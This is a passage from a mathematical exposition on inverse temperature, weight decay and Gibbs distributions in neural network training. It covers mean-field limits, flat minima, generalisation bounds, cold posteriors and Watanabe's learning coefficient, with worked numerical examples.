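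NβG(θ) = (Nβ/2) R(θ) + (βλ/2)(‖θ₁‖² + … + ‖θ_N‖²).

The factor N multiplies the risk R but cancels in the weight decay term, because G contains the average of the ‖θᵢ‖², not their sum. Widening the network therefore constrains its output more tightly to the data without constraining individual neurons further. For the linear neurons in the previous section, the output variance is 1/(Nβ(1 + λ)), which shrinks as N grows, while the variance of each weight stays close to 1/(βλ).

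The factor N in Nβ offsets the small effect a single neuron has on G. The conditional density of one neuron given the others is therefore close to exp(−βΨ)/Z. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) bases its analysis on this conditional density.

Nitanda shows how quickly the two descriptions agree as N grows. Let c be the largest second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and let q bound the average squared output of a neuron drawn from ρ*. Then the lowest free energy of the N-neuron network, divided by N, exceeds the lowest neuron-level free energy by at most cq/(2N). The relative entropy between the network-level distribution and N independent draws from ρ* is therefore at most βcq/2 for any N. In the linear example this bound is 46, while the true value is 0.74 at every width. Earlier bounds contained the log-Sobolev constant, which can shrink exponentially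 as β grows, so the width they required could grow exponentially. Nitanda's bound on the free energy depends on β only through q.

### The risk of a wide network

For N neurons with D weights each at inverse temperature Nβ, the quadratic formula gives an excess of ND/(2Nβ) = D/(2β), which does not depend on the number of neurons. Mei and colleagues (2018) prove a result of the same form without a quadratic approximation. Under their boundedness conditions, the risk of ρ* exceeds the smallest achievable risk by at most CD/β, where C does not depend on D, N or β. For training with noise, they therefore require β to be at least a constant times D, where the constant depends on the desired accuracy. With a thousand neurons of a hundred weights each, the neuron-level β must be at least that constant times 100, the number of weights per neuron, rather than times 100,000, the total number of weights.

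The printed bound needs a small correction because it compares ρ* with the smallest risk of a network without weight decay, but weight decay biases the weights at every temperature. In the linear example with y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the risk of ρ* is 0.0083 at every β, although a network with zero risk exists. Linear neurons violate the boundedness conditions, but weight decay biases bounded neurons in the same way. The proof supports the bound if the smallest value of R(ρ) + λ∫‖θ‖²ρ(dθ), which is 0.091 in the example, replaces the smallest risk. The theorem of Mei and colleagues about trained networks of finite width already uses this comparison.

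### Weight decay is not a temperature

The linear example separates the two parameters cleanly.

| λ | β | Output | Risk | Standard deviation of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.0083 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.0083 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Weight decay λ determines the bias, and β determines how far the weights fluctuate around their average. The two interact because the confining Gaussian has variance 1/(βλ). Raising the temperature at fixed λ therefore adds noise and lets the weights move farther from the origin. To keep the confining region fixed, λ must rise in proportion to the temperature.

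In general β also affects the network's output. Suppose each neuron computes θ²x and the only training example is x = y = 1. Then ρ* is a Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance v equals the network's output. The Gibbs equation becomes βv(λ + 2(v − 1)) = 1. For λ = 0.1, the output approaches 0.95 as β goes to infinity, and is 0.955 at β = 100, exactly 1 at β = 10 and 1.33 at β = 1. Noise raises the output by widening the distribution, weight decay lowers it, and the two effects cancel at β = 10.

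Networks with normalised weights are an exception. At a fixed step size, weight decay does change their temperature, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues found.

### Depth against width

When the energy has several minima, β also determines how the probability divides between them. Consider two well-separated minima A and B with energies L_A and L_B, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians. If β is large enough for the energy to be nearly quadratic wherever the probability is appreciable, the probability of being near A is a Gaussian integral,

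p_A ≈ exp(−βL_A) (2π/β)^(d/2) / (Z √det H_A).

The determinant is the product of the curvatures. Dividing by the same expression for B gives

p_A/p_B ≈ √(det H_B/det H_A) × exp(β(L_B − L_A)).

Jastrzębski and colleagues obtain the same ratio, apart from the factor of four in their temperature. The exponential, the only part that depends on β, favours the deeper well, and the square root favours the wider one. Equivalently, the more probable well has the lower L + (T/2) log det H, where the second term comes from entropy.

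Suppose the deeper well has an energy 0.1 lower than the wide well but 100 times the curvature in every direction. It is then 10^(−d) × exp(0.1β) times as probable as the other, so the two are equally probable at β ≈ 23d.

| Number of weights d | β for 10% in the deeper well | β for 50% | β for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 45 |
| 10 | 208 | 230 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 23,004 | 23,026 | 23,048 |

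The crossover moves in proportion to d, but the range of β over which it happens stays 44 units wide. With a thousand weights, a 0.2 per cent change in β across the crossover moves most of the probability from one well to the other. In one dimension the change is gradual. The first entry is unreliable because the Gaussian approximation at β = 1 would require the well to stay quadratic far above its minimum. At the crossover, the average excess loss within each well is d/(2β) = 0.022 for every d, so the approximation is reasonable if both wells are close to quadratic up to several times that height.

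The competition between energy and entropy matters only if low minima tend to be narrow. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues compared it to the same competition in physics in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018). *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks* (2018) studied a model landscape with 400 weights and found that lower minima are narrower. The effect weakened as the number of layers increased, and in very deep networks the minima had almost the same width whatever their loss. Experiments with small networks showed the same pattern.

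### What this says about flat minima

The ratio p_A/p_B is often cited to explain why noisy training finds flat minima, meaning minima with low curvature. For isotropic Gaussian noise and long enough training, it shows that a wide well can be more probable than a deeper one, and that with many weights it remains so up to very large β. It does not show that the wider minimum predicts better on new data.

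Width can also matter where the loss is constant. If the energy is ½k(u)v², the line v = 0 is a valley floor of zero loss along which the curvature k varies. Integrating the Gibbs density over v gives a density for u proportional to 1/√k(u), so a point with 100 times the curvature has a tenth of the density. The average force along the floor, −(T/2) × k′/k, points towards lower curvature and vanishes without noise. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) calls such forces entropic. It follows paths of minimum loss between trained networks and finds that the curvature rises away from the endpoints. If 100 directions double their curvature halfway along a path, the density there is lower by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, even if the loss does not rise. These reductions do not depend on β, whereas the reduction caused by a loss barrier grows with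 β.

However, a push towards lower curvature does not show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as minibatch noise can be, v has variance η/(2B) and the average force along the floor is −ηk′/(4B). This force also points towards flatter places, but it is not the gradient of T times an entropy.

Flatness is also hard to measure. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) recounts how Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested that flat minima generalise better, and Dinh and colleagues replied that rescaling the weights between layers can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function. For the model f(x) = a·w·x with loss (1 − aw)², the curvature across the valley of solutions is 2(a² + w²). It is 4 at a = w = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, w = 0.1, although both give the same function.

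The objection is weaker against the volume that a Gibbs distribution measures. The rescaling that takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies a by 10 and divides w by 10, so it preserves areas. A region around (1, 1) and its stretched image around (10, 0.1) have the same loss and the same area, so without weight decay they contribute equally to the Gibbs integral. But volume still depends on how the network is parametrised when a neuron has different numbers of input and output weights. If a ReLU neuron has 100 input weights and one output weight, doubling the input weights and halving the output weight leaves its function unchanged but multiplies volumes by 2⁹⁹. The entropy term therefore favours large input weights and a small output weight, until weight decay counteracts this growth.

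Jastrzębski and colleagues accept that sharp minima can predict as well as wide ones, but argue that SGD does not find them. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1 and batches of 25 to 1,000 examples. The largest curvature at the end of training fell as the ratio of step size to batch size rose. The two-well formula predicts this trend, but the networks contained normalisation layers. Larger steps make the weights of such networks longer, which lowers the curvature without changing the function.

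One can also build the preference for width into the objective. *Entropy-SGD* (2016) replaces the loss at x by minus the local entropy, which is

log ∫ exp(−L(x′) − (γ/2)‖x − x′‖²) dx′.

The parameter γ limits how far from x the integral reaches, and β stays fixed at 1. At the bottom of a one-dimensional well of curvature k, this objective equals L + ½ log(k + γ) plus a constant. If two wells have curvatures 1 and 100 and the narrow one's loss is 0.1 lower, the wide well has the lower objective for γ below about 446, and the narrow one does above that. So γ acts much like β in the two-well example.

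### Small β and the Gaussian prior

At high temperature the entropy and weight decay outweigh the loss. Without the loss, the Gibbs density of a neuron is a Gaussian π with mean zero and variance 1/(βλ) for each weight, which serves as the prior. Tzen and Raginsky (2020), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Lazy Training in Two-Layer Neural Nets*, bound the distance between ρ* and this prior. In the notation used here, their bounds are

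KL(ρ*‖π) ≤ κβ/λ and (Wasserstein distance)² ≤ κ/λ²,

where κ depends only on how large the target and the neuron outputs are and how fast they vary.

The Wasserstein bound does not involve β because the loss pulls a neuron with only limited force, while the pull of weight decay grows with distance, so the loss can shift a neuron only by a distance of order 1/λ. The prior has standard deviation 1/√(βλ), which grows as β falls. As β goes to zero, both the size of the shift relative to this spread and the relative entropy therefore go to zero.

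The linear example has exactly this form. If r = y − m is the remaining error, the relative entropy is βr²/(2λ) and the squared Wasserstein distance is r²/λ². For λ = 0.1 and y = 1, the neurons move by 0.909 at every β. At β = 100 this is about three standard deviations of the prior, and the relative entropy is 4.1. At β = 0.01 it is 3 per cent of a standard deviation and the relative entropy is 0.0004, so a single neuron is practically indistinguishable from a draw from the prior. The infinitely wide network still outputs 0.909, while under the prior it would output 0.

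A network can therefore stay close to its prior and still fit the data. Tzen and Raginsky use this to study lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. They choose β = D/ε and λ = 1/ε for a small ε, so the noise is low and weight decay is strong. The neurons then stay within a distance of order ε of the prior. If some distribution ρ° represents the target exactly, comparing its free energy with that of ρ* gives

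R(ρ*) ≤ (2/β) KL(ρ°‖π).

The risk is therefore of order ε as long as KL(ρ°‖π) is of order D.

The bounds require neurons with limited outputs and gradients. The squared neurons θ²x violate this condition, and their distribution ρ* moves away from the prior as the temperature rises. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the prior has variance 100 but ρ* has variance 2.8, because neurons drawn from the prior would produce a very large output. The relative entropy between ρ* and the prior is zero at β = 10, 1.3 at β = 0.1, and grows without limit as β goes to zero.

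At finite width, a good fit also requires a large Nβ. In the linear example with β = 0.01, a network of 1,000 neurons has an output with mean 0.909 and standard deviation 0.30. With 100,000 neurons the standard deviation falls to 0.03, although the individual neurons are just as noisy.

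## Inverse temperature and generalisation

The loss that matters in practice is the test loss, the average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. It equals the training loss plus a gap. Raising β lowers the training loss, but it also makes the weights depend more on the n training examples, which can widen the gap. The largest β therefore may not give the lowest test loss.

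### A bound on the gap

Suppose the loss on any single example lies between 0 and 1. The expected gap for a weight vector drawn from the Gibbs distribution is then at most

β/(2n).

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) restates this bound from a 2016 paper that used Hoeffding's lemma.

A short proof replaces one training example z with a fresh example z′. This multiplies the Gibbs density by a factor proportional to

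exp(−(β/n)[ℓ(θ, z′) − ℓ(θ, z)]).

The exponent varies by at most 2β/n over all θ. By Hoeffding's lemma, reweighting a distribution in this way changes it by a relative entropy of at most (2β/n)²/8 = β²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 then changes by at most the square root of half of this, which is β/(2n). The loss on z is one such quantity. It is a training loss under the original density and a test loss under the new one, because z is no longer in the training set. Averaging the change in loss over all n examples gives the gap between test and training loss.

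Weight decay cancels in the ratio of the two densities, so the bound holds with or without it. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound either.

There is also an exact formula, given in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information* (2021) and extended to other information measures in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022). Draw a training set S, weights θ from its Gibbs distribution, and weights θ′ from the Gibbs distribution of an independent training set. The logarithm of the Gibbs density for S is −βL_S plus terms for the regulariser and the partition function, and those terms have the same average at θ and θ′. Hence

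β × gap = average of [log p_S(θ) − log p_S(θ′)].

The right-hand side measures how strongly the weights depend on the data. Information theorists call it the symmetrised KL information.

### The best β on paper

Near a quadratic minimum, the average excess training loss is d/(2β) for d weights. Adding the bound on the gap gives

d/(2β) + β/(2n),

which is smallest at β = √(nd), where it equals √(d/n). For n = 1,000,000 and d = 100, this means β = 10,000 and a total of 0.01, half from each term.

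Xu and Raginsky avoid the quadratic assumption and pay for it with a weaker guarantee. For a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in weight space, and a suitable Gaussian prior, they take β = n^(3/4) d^(1/4). The expected test loss then exceeds the best achievable one by at most

½ (d/n)^(1/4) (3 + R²),

where R is the distance from the centre of the prior to the best weights. In the same example β is 100,000 and the guarantee is no better than 0.15.

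Neither calculation is useful for real networks. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, √(d/n) = 4.5, but the loss cannot exceed 1. The value is this large partly because d/(2β) also counts flat directions, as the previous section explained, but counting only 10,000 directions still gives 0.45.

The bound β/(2n) also has to cover every possible data set. Suppose the labels are coin flips. Every network then has a test error of ½, but a large network at large β can fit the training labels almost perfectly, so the gap between training and test error is close to ½. A bound that doesn't depend on the data must be at least this large. The bound β/(2n) equals ½ at β = n and is almost uninformative above that.

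### Bounds that use the data

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, get around this by looking at the whole range of temperatures. Write the Gibbs density as a prior times exp(−β × loss), and let Z(β) be its partition function. Differentiating gives

−(d/dβ) log Z(β) = average training loss at β.

So −log Z(β) is the area under the curve of average training loss between 0 and β. The relative entropy of the Gibbs distribution to the prior is the part of that area, A, that lies above the final level of the curve. A standard PAC-Bayesian theorem, which bounds the test error of a random predictor by its divergence from the prior, turns A into a guarantee. If the training loss at β has reached zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test loss is at most

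2(A + log(2√n/δ))/n.

As β rises from zero, the training loss falls faster with real labels than with random ones, so the area under the loss curve is smaller. A network that fits both perfectly at β = 64,000 can therefore have a good generalisation guarantee for the real labels and none for the random ones, because the training losses differ at high temperature.

Maurer and colleagues tested this with 8,000 examples from MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and from CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). They trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 1,500 units by noisy minibatch gradient descent, at values of β from 0 to 64,000. On random labels, the training error fell to about 0.1 or below, while the bound correctly stayed above ½. On the real labels, the bound was just above the test error. For comparison, β/(2n) is 4 at β = 64,000.

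The experimental bounds are not rigorous. Even the smallest network had 392,500 weights, and the theory would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ to guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. Maurer and colleagues instead rescale the area by a factor chosen so that random labels give a predicted error of at least ½, and assume that the same factor works for the real labels. The bounds are looser when the task covers all ten MNIST classes, where a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4 per cent had a bound of 24.7 per cent.

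Gibbs distributions with a single β may also be the wrong family to optimise over. *Chaining Meets Chain Rule* (Asadi and Abbe, 2019) bounds the generalisation gap by a sum over the network's layers. Minimising the training loss plus the corresponding penalty gives a modified Gibbs distribution with a vector of temperatures.

### One draw or an average

The bounds above concern the loss of one random weight vector, or the average loss of many. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many weight vectors before computing the loss, and the best β for these averaged predictions can be different.

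Suppose a model has a single weight θ and loss ½(θ − z)², where the examples z have variance 1 around an unknown mean. The prior on θ is a standard Gaussian, and the unknown mean is drawn from the same distribution. The Gibbs distribution then has mean βz̄/(1 + β), where z̄ is the average of the n examples, and variance 1/(1 + β). It equals the Bayesian posterior when β = n. For n = 100 the values are as follows.

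| β | Gap | Excess test loss of one draw | Excess test loss of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.376 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.054 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.00495 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 | 0.00499 |
| no noise | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.00500 |

The generalisation gap is β/((1 + β)n). It grows in proportion to β at first, like the bound, but then levels off. A single draw does best without noise, because cooling removes its random error and barely widens the gap. The average prediction does best at exactly β = n, but cooling further makes it only about 1 per cent worse.

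### Cold posteriors

The prior and the likelihood are correct in this toy model but may not be for neural networks. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues got better predictions from cold posteriors, which have β > n. They mainly tested ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and a combined convolutional and recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, they saw clear gains at posterior temperatures from just below 1/10 down to 10⁻⁴, which correspond to β between 500,000 and 500 million.

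The strongest challenge came from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which tested the same two architectures. Its Bayesian networks at temperature 1 outperformed SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. Rerunning the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation made the benefit of cooling disappear, while batch normalisation had little influence on it. The paper suggests that cooling might still help when the test data differ in kind from the training data.

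Augmentation plausibly matters because shifted and mirrored copies of an image provide more evidence than a single example, but the likelihood still counts the image once. Cooling restores some of the missing weight. Careful labelling can have a similar effect. If a data set keeps only images on which k people independently agree, the probability of a label is proportional to the k-th power of the probability that one person would give it, so the likelihood should be raised to the power k.

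Cheng and colleagues review later work in which the cold posterior effect could persist even when augmentation was treated in a properly Bayesian way. Other work found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect when a Langevin-type sampler drew the weights, but that the choice of prior hardly mattered with cruder approximations to the posterior.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments, from November 2026, used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds per setting. Methods that use an independent Gaussian for each weight gained most from cooling but remained the weakest even at their best temperature. A partial explanation for the gain is that independent Gaussians can overestimate the variance of the predictions, which cooling reduces. Ensembles whose members repel one another in weight space barely responded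 to temperature, while those with repulsion between the networks' outputs responded slightly. Both kinds of ensemble often matched or beat SGD. The tuning budget was small and the prior widths were fixed, so the ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that temperature sensitivity depends on the method.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) ran Bayesian deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, at five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Over 50 seeds, scores were higher at lower temperatures. The paper also cites a theorem that tempering leaves predictions unaffected under several conditions, including a large sample. The toy model behaves this way when the sample is large, but a reinforcement learner starts with little data.

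Data augmentation, overly clean labels, poor priors and poor approximations can each make a colder distribution predict better, and how much each contributes varies between experiments. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation first and then tuning the temperature on validation data, which is sensible whatever the cause.

### Temperature and sample size in wide networks

Shang and colleagues have proved a theorem about how β should scale with n for the neuron-level distribution. They study networks whose neurons σ(w·x) have weight vectors w of length 1, with no offsets and no trained output weights. The inputs are D-dimensional standard Gaussians. In the simplest case, the target is a single neuron σ(w*·x) with an unknown direction w*, and the labels contain bounded noise. The energy is the mean squared error on n examples, and weight decay is unnecessary because the weight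 vectors have fixed length.

Let T = 1/β be the neuron-level temperature. If TD is small enough, then with high probability the mean squared difference between the network at the free-energy minimum and the target is at most a constant times

D log(Dn)/n + TD(2 + log(1/(TD))).

This drops constants inside the first logarithm and a small term for the failure probability. The first term comes from estimating D unknowns from n examples, and the second comes from the noise. For D = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the two terms compare as follows.

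| Neuron-level β | Estimation term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.066 |
| 100,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0089 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 |

Once β is about n, cooling further improves the bound very little and slows training, so Shang and colleagues identify β ≈ n as the fastest choice that keeps the best statistical rate. The same bound holds at T = 0, for a minimiser of the training loss with no entropy term. The bound therefore shows how much noise is compatible with the best rate, but it is not evidence that noise improves the estimate.

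This β is defined at the neuron level, while the Bayesian posterior's is defined at the network level. With N neurons, a neuron-level β of n corresponds to a network-level β of Nn, whereas the posterior has a network-level β of n, up to a constant set by the label noise. For a thousand neurons, the theorem's β therefore corresponds to a posterior temperature of roughly 0.001. If the network has many more neurons than examples, the ordinary posterior corresponds to a neuron-level T far above 1.

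At low temperature almost all the neurons gather near w*, even though the entropy term favours spreading them evenly over the sphere. At large T they no longer gather in any small region, and the change happens around T = 1. For some activations w* and −w* are indistinguishable, and the theorem then allows two clusters. If the target is a weighted average of M neurons with well-separated directions, a cluster forms near each direction, with a share of the neurons close to that direction's weight in the average. The error is then of order MD/n, up to logarithmic factors, though the constant can grow quickly with M unless the directions are nearly perpendicular.

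Methods with fixed features do much worse. Their error is at least about the label noise variance times D^k/n, where k is the lowest nonzero degree in the activation's Hermite expansion. With k = 3 and D = 100, the error after a million examples is still at least about as large as the noise variance. For the trained neurons, k affects only the constants.

The result has two serious limits. It describes the end point of training, and the guaranteed time to reach it is exponential in n. It also requires the activation to match the target. Shang and colleagues construct a target that depends on one direction through a function other than the activation, and the method fails on this target however many examples it gets.

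### The hidden layer as a kernel

Fixing the output weights removes half of the learning problem. Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, restore it by letting the output weights adjust instantly to the hidden layer. A hidden neuron with weights w and output h(x; w) then has an output weight a(w) that is always optimal for the current distribution ρ of hidden neurons. Choosing ρ amounts to choosing a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs,

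k(x, x′) = ∫ h(x; w) h(x′; w) ρ(dw),

and the output layer performs regression with that kernel.

The network's output is no longer linear in ρ, because a(w) also depends on ρ, but the objective is still convex in ρ. The output is linear in aρ, and the penalty on the output weights, the integral of (aρ)²/ρ, is jointly convex in aρ and ρ. Minimising over aρ preserves convexity.

In their set-up the temperature T multiplies the weight penalties, which are (λ_a/2)a² and (λ_w/2)‖w‖² per neuron. For one output and the squared loss, the optimal output weight is

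a(w) = E[(y − f(x)) h(x; w)]/(Tλ_a),

and the Gibbs equation becomes

ρ*(w) ∝ exp(½λ_a a(w)² − ½λ_w‖w‖²).

The density relative to the Gaussian prior is highest for neurons whose output correlates with the remaining error, so training increases the kernel's alignment with the target. When the target depends on one direction of the input, this alignment grows from order 1/√D to a constant independent of D.

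Takakura and Suzuki show that label noise biases the hidden layer towards kernels with many degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent functions the output layer can fit. Such a kernel lowers the training loss by fitting some of the noise, which does not help on new examples. They propose adding further random errors to the labels during training, which penalises the degrees of freedom, and prove that this procedure also converges to its global optimum.

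## Vanishing noise when the energy is fixed

The energy L of a finite network is a fixed function of its weights. As β grows without bound, the distribution exp(−βL)/Z concentrates on the weights with the lowest energy. Neural networks nearly always have many such weight vectors, and the shape of L around each one determines its share of the probability, even as the noise vanishes.

### Concentration on the lowest energies

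Add a constant to L so that its lowest value is zero, and write V(ε) for the volume of the set of weights with L ≤ ε. Suppose that Z is finite at some inverse temperature β₀. For any larger β, the weights with energy above ε contribute little to Z(β):

∫_{L ≥ ε} exp(−βL) dθ ≤ exp(−(β − β₀)ε) Z(β₀).

The weights with energy below ε/2 contribute at least exp(−βε/2) V(ε/2). Dividing one by the other gives

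P(L ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−βε/2) × [exp(β₀ε) Z(β₀)/V(ε/2)].

The bracket does not depend on β, so the probability goes to zero as β grows. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) gives a proof along these lines, which needs neither smoothness nor a finite number of minima. With many weights, V(ε/2) is very small and the bracket is very large, so β has to be correspondingly large before the bound falls below 1.

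The same two estimates show that −T log Z tends to the lowest energy as T → 0, which is Laplace's principle. Since −T log Z is the lowest free energy, the entropy term does not affect this minimum value in the limit, although it still affects where the probability concentrates.

Low energy does not by itself keep the weights near a minimiser, because the energy may approach its lowest value only at infinity. Take two weights with

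L(u, v) = v² exp(u²) + 1/(1 + u²).

Integrating exp(−βL) over v leaves a constant times exp(−u²/2 − β/(1 + u²)), so Z is finite. But the energy approaches zero only as |u| goes to infinity, so the probability moves outward as β grows. It concentrates around |u| ≈ (2β)^(1/4), which is 12 at β = 10,000 and 38 at β = 1,000,000. To prevent this, the energy must stay at least a fixed amount above its minimum everywhere outside a neighbourhood of the minimisers. Weight decay guarantees both this condition and a finite Z for any continuous loss that is bounded below.

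### Isolated minima and smooth valleys

Any difference in depth between two wells decides the matter in the limit, since the factor exp(β(L_B − L_A)) eventually beats any difference in width. (The crossover described earlier happens at finite β.) If the depths are exactly equal, that factor is 1 and the widths alone set the shares. For finitely many isolated minima with positive curvature in every direction, the limit gives minimum j a probability proportional to

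det(H_j)^(−1/2),

where H_j is its Hessian. Bras credits this result to Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*. It follows from adding up one Gaussian integral per minimum, and *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) writes out the resulting partition function for d weights as exp(−βL_min) (2π/β)^(d/2) times the sum of these factors.

Minimisers often form a smooth curve or surface instead. The Gaussian integral then runs only over the directions perpendicular to that set, and the limiting density per unit of length or area is proportional to det(H⊥)^(−1/2), where H⊥ is the Hessian in those directions. This generalises the 1/√k density along a valley floor to floors of any dimension. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this limit in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* for a connected set of minima that is bounded and has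 no edge, if the energy rises quadratically away from the set and keeps growing far from it. Under a further bound on how sharply the set bends, the average distance that probability must move to reach the limit is at most a constant times √T.

Every minimiser in the set keeps a positive density in that limit, so vanishing noise does not select a single one, unlike weight decay, which usually leaves only a few. Masiha and colleagues use this by drawing low-temperature samples to search the whole set for the minimiser that is worst by a separate criterion.

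Hwang also covers minimisers that form several pieces of different dimension. In the limit of vanishing noise, the highest-dimensional pieces have all the probability. Suppose the minimisers in a plane are an isolated point and a separate ring of radius 1, with curvature k in every direction at the point and across the ring. The point then has 1/√(2πβk) times the probability of the ring, which is 4 per cent at βk = 100 and 0.04 per cent at βk = 1,000,000.

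### Degenerate minima and the learning coefficient

The determinant formula fails when a curvature is zero at an isolated minimum, as for L = θ⁴. The limit then depends on how fast the volume V(ε) of the set L ≤ ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. For L = θ² this set is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). For L = θ⁴ its length is 2ε^(1/4), which is much longer when ε is small.

For a wide class of energies, including all analytic ones on a bounded region, the volume behaves like

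V(ε) ≈ c ε^Λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced into learning theory, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (The usual symbol for the learning coefficient is λ, which means weight decay here.) *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a plain introduction. At a minimum with positive curvature in all d directions, V is the volume of an ellipsoid and Λ = d/2. At degenerate minima Λ can be smaller, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) interprets it as half the number of parameters that one needs to specify.

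The volume determines the partition function through Z = β∫ exp(−βε) V(ε) dε, which gives

Z ≈ c Γ(1 + Λ) β^(−Λ) (log β)^(m−1).

The average energy is −d(log Z)/dβ, so the excess energy is Λ/β to leading order, in place of the d/(2β) of a quadratic minimum. For L = θ² the excess is exactly 1/(2β), and for L = θ⁴ it is exactly 1/(4β). At β = 10,000 the weight has a standard deviation of 0.058 in the quartic well and 0.007 in the quadratic one, so its spread is about eight times as large with half the excess energy.

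Suppose that one energy has a quartic and a quadratic minimum, equally deep and far apart. The quartic well has mass 1.81β^(−1/4) and the quadratic well 1.77β^(−1/2). The ratio of the first to the second grows like β^(1/4), so all the probability slowly concentrates at the quartic minimum, the more degenerate one, as β → ∞. If the quadratic minimum is even slightly deeper, the probability concentrates there instead.

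| β | Quartic mass over quadratic mass, equal depth | The same, if the quartic minimum is 0.001 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 0.0005 |

Bras restates a general theorem of Athreya and Hwang (2010). If rescaling each coordinate near each minimum by a suitable power of T makes the energy proportional to T, then as T → 0 the minima with the smallest sum of powers share all the probability. For L = x² + y⁴ + xy², the powers are ½ for x and ¼ for y, so the excess energy is 3/(4β). Bras gives a recipe for finding the powers when the energy grows like a polynomial of degree up to eight, and shows that the recipe can fail from degree ten on without an additional assumption.

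Minimisers can also be degenerate because they cross, as in Levine's example L = a²b² on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The minimisers are the two axes, and V(ε) = 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so Λ = ½ and m = 2. Along each axis the curvature vanishes at the origin, and Hwang's density becomes proportional to 1/|a| on the a-axis, which has an infinite integral. All the probability therefore moves to the origin as β grows, but only logarithmically. The square where |a| and |b| are below 0.1 holds 42 per cent of the probability at β = 10⁶ and 69 per cent at β = 10¹². The distribution at any realistic β can be far from its limit, even when that limit is a single point.

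Watanabe's main theorem concerns Bayesian posteriors, where the number of examples n plays the role of β. The negative logarithm of the partition function is n times the average loss of the true distribution on the sample, plus Λ log n − (m − 1) log log n and a bounded random term. The expected error on new data is Λ/n to leading order. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly and that its likelihood is analytic, which in general rules out ReLU kinks. When the expansion is applied near each solution separately, the local value of Λ determines which of several equal-loss solutions the posterior favours, and *Patterning* (2026) builds on this. Levine calls it an open question whether gradient descent favours the same solutions. Few networks have a known Λ. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), it is known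 exactly for deep linear networks and some special cases with one hidden layer, but there is no general formula for smooth activations.

Watanabe's theorem also keeps the prior fixed as n grows. A Gaussian prior has variance 1/(βλ), so a fixed prior means a fixed product βλ, and the weight decay λ in the energy shrinks like 1/β. If λ stays fixed instead, the energy θ⁴ + λθ²/2 has an ordinary quadratic minimum, and the quartic term determines the distribution's shape only while βλ² is small. Which minimisers the distribution concentrates on can therefore depend on how λ and β change together.

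### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows this is f(x) = u·v·x, trained on x = y = 1 with loss ½(uv − 1)². Its minimisers form the hyperbola uv = 1, which has one branch with both weights positive and a mirror image with both negative. On the positive branch, write

u = e^a, v = e^(−a).

At a = 0 the weights are balanced, and when |a| is large, one weight is large and the other small. The curvature across the valley is u² + v², so Hwang's formula gives a density proportional to 1/√(u² + v²) per unit of length. A change da moves the point a distance √(u² + v²) da along the valley. The square roots cancel, so the density is uniform in a.

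In the coordinates w = uv and a = ½ log(u/v), du dv = dw da, and the Gibbs factor exp(−β(w − 1)²/2) does not depend on a. The density therefore puts as much mass between a = 5 and a = 6, where u goes from 148 to 403 at w = 1, as between a = 0 and a = 1. Since a runs from −∞ to ∞, the density cannot be normalised. As we already know, this network has no Gibbs distribution at any β without weight decay.

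Weight decay makes the energy depend on a. On the valley it adds (λ/2)(u² + v²) = λ cosh 2a to the energy, and the density along the valley becomes

exp(−βλ cosh 2a)/K₀(βλ),

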